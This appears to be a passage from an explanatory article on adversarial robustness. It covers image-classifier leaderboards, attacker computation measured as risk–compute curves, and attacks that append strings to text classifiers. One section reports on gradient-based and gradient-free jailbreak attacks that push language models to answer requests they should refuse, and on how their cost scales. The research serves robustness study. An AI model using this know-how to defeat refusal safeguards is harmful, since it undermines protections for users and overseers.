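| CIFAR-100 | Maximum, 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet | Maximum, 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, so it may not include the best current ones. The rows use different budgets and data, so the table doesn't show that ImageNet networks are more robust than CIFAR-100 ones. The median distance is above the budget in every row except CIFAR-100.

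All four leaders use a method from *MeanSparse* (Amini et al., 2024). After training, it replaces a network's internal values with their average whenever they are close to it, which blocks small disturbances. This could also flatten the gradient, so Amini and colleagues built an attack that penalises changes to the affected values. The attack lowered accuracy more than 50-step PGD did, but they report that a significant gain remained. They ran this test themselves on a small CIFAR-10 network, so it is weaker evidence than an independent attack on the leaders would be.

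On the 1,000 images that Reznik and colleagues used, Swin-L scores 62.3% without this method. The ImageNet leader, which adds the method to a Swin-L, scores 62.1%, but on different images, so the two scores don't show that the method has no effect. Swin-L can be compared more fairly with classifiers tested on the same 1,000 images, where ConvNeXt-L scores 60.1%, ViT-B 49.7% and ResNet-101 42.2%.

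The leaderboard doesn't directly show how much accuracy networks lose when they are made robust. Bunzel compared 30 robust ImageNet networks with ordinary networks of the same design and found that the robust ones were, on average, 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

A network can also rank high and have boundaries in different places from where people would draw them. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images that pairs of robust networks classified differently, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On images from its own pairs, each network predicted a person's choice about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of other people predicted it at least 85% of the time.

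### Counting the attacker's computation

Computer security often rates a system by the work needed to break it. For a classifier, that work is the number of gradient steps multiplied by the arithmetic in each step. Two networks with equal step counts and equal distances can require very different amounts of work, because a network with ten times as many weights needs about ten times as much arithmetic per step.

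Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, apply this measure to language models that generate text. They count an attack as successful if the model answers a request it should refuse. For each limit on the number of steps, they record the share of attacks that have succeeded and the average number of arithmetic operations per attack. Plotting the share against the average gives a *risk–compute curve*. They summarise the curve by the average number of operations at which half the attacks have succeeded, or infinity if the share never reaches half.

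The summary handles censored runs much as the median does. Suppose five of ten attacks succeed, at steps 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, and the other five never do. By step 4, half have succeeded and the average attack has used 3.2 steps, because each unfinished one has used 4. If each step takes 10 trillion operations, the summary is 32 trillion operations, and letting the attacks run longer wouldn't change it.

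With a gradient-based attack, the computation needed for 50% success rose from 20 trillion operations on a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights to 400 trillion on one with 7 billion. Most of this twentyfold increase arises because each step takes more computation on the larger model, which has 14 times as many weights. The attack needed only slightly more steps.

The ranking again depends on the attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training. Two attacks that use no gradients needed more computation to reach 50% on the safety-trained version than on the original. The gradient-based attack reached 50% within ten steps only on the safety-trained version. An attacker would choose the method that works with the least computation, so the minimum computation across several attacks is a better summary than the figure for any single attack.

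### Text classifiers

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. They took language models from two families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, replaced the last layer with one that scores the two classes, and trained each model on 20,000 examples. The Pythia classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion weights. The attacks added a short string to the end of each text. The researchers counted only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, since otherwise a mistake could reflect poor ability instead of poor robustness.

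Larger classifiers weren't reliably harder to fool. On movie reviews, the gradient-based attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million.

The success rate rose smoothly with the attacker's computation, but the effect of model size depended on how that computation was measured. Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more iterations to reach a given success rate, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed similar numbers. In both families, attacking a larger model always took more arithmetic operations, because each query takes more. Howe and colleagues therefore divided the attacker's computation by the amount used to train the original language model. By this measure, larger models were still usually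 harder to attack, though not in every combination of family, task and attack.

Adversarial training had a clearer effect. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. On the spam task, an attack using a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after a small amount of it.

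Howe and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needs to keep a 2% success rate on spam as the defender trains for longer. On a logarithmic plot of the attacker's computation against the defender's, the slope was below 1 for every Pythia model they studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much computation when the defender doubles the training. Larger models increased the computation the attacker needed relative to the defender's, so they suggest that defence could eventually gain the advantage. This extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested and concerns one kind of defence.

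### What changes when the input is made of words

A word can't change by a small amount, the way a pixel can change by 1/255. Language models split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and represent each token by a list of numbers. The gradient describes how the score would change if those numbers moved slightly, but almost no point between two tokens corresponds to a token. The search can therefore use the gradient only to find promising replacements, which it must then test.

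In the gradient-based attack on text that Ehghaghi and colleagues used, one step includes a gradient calculation and 128 trials of candidate texts. By their accounting, a step takes about 131 times as much computation as running the model once on the same text, whereas a gradient step on an image takes about three times as much as one run.

An image's distance to the boundary is at most the number of steps times the step size. Changing a token has no step size, so this bound also has no direct equivalent for text. One could count changed tokens instead, much as some image attacks count changed pixels. But in the gradient-based attack of Howe and colleagues, every altered text has exactly ten added tokens, whether the search took one iteration or a hundred, so the iteration count measures only how hard it was to find a string that works.

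An edit of a few words can also change a text's correct label, whereas a pixel change of 1/255 almost never changes an image's. Adding "not" to a favourable review, for example, may make it unfavourable, and the classifier is then right to change its label. In two of Howe's tasks this can't happen, because the correct label depends only on parts of the text that the attack leaves unchanged. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a random sample by hand.
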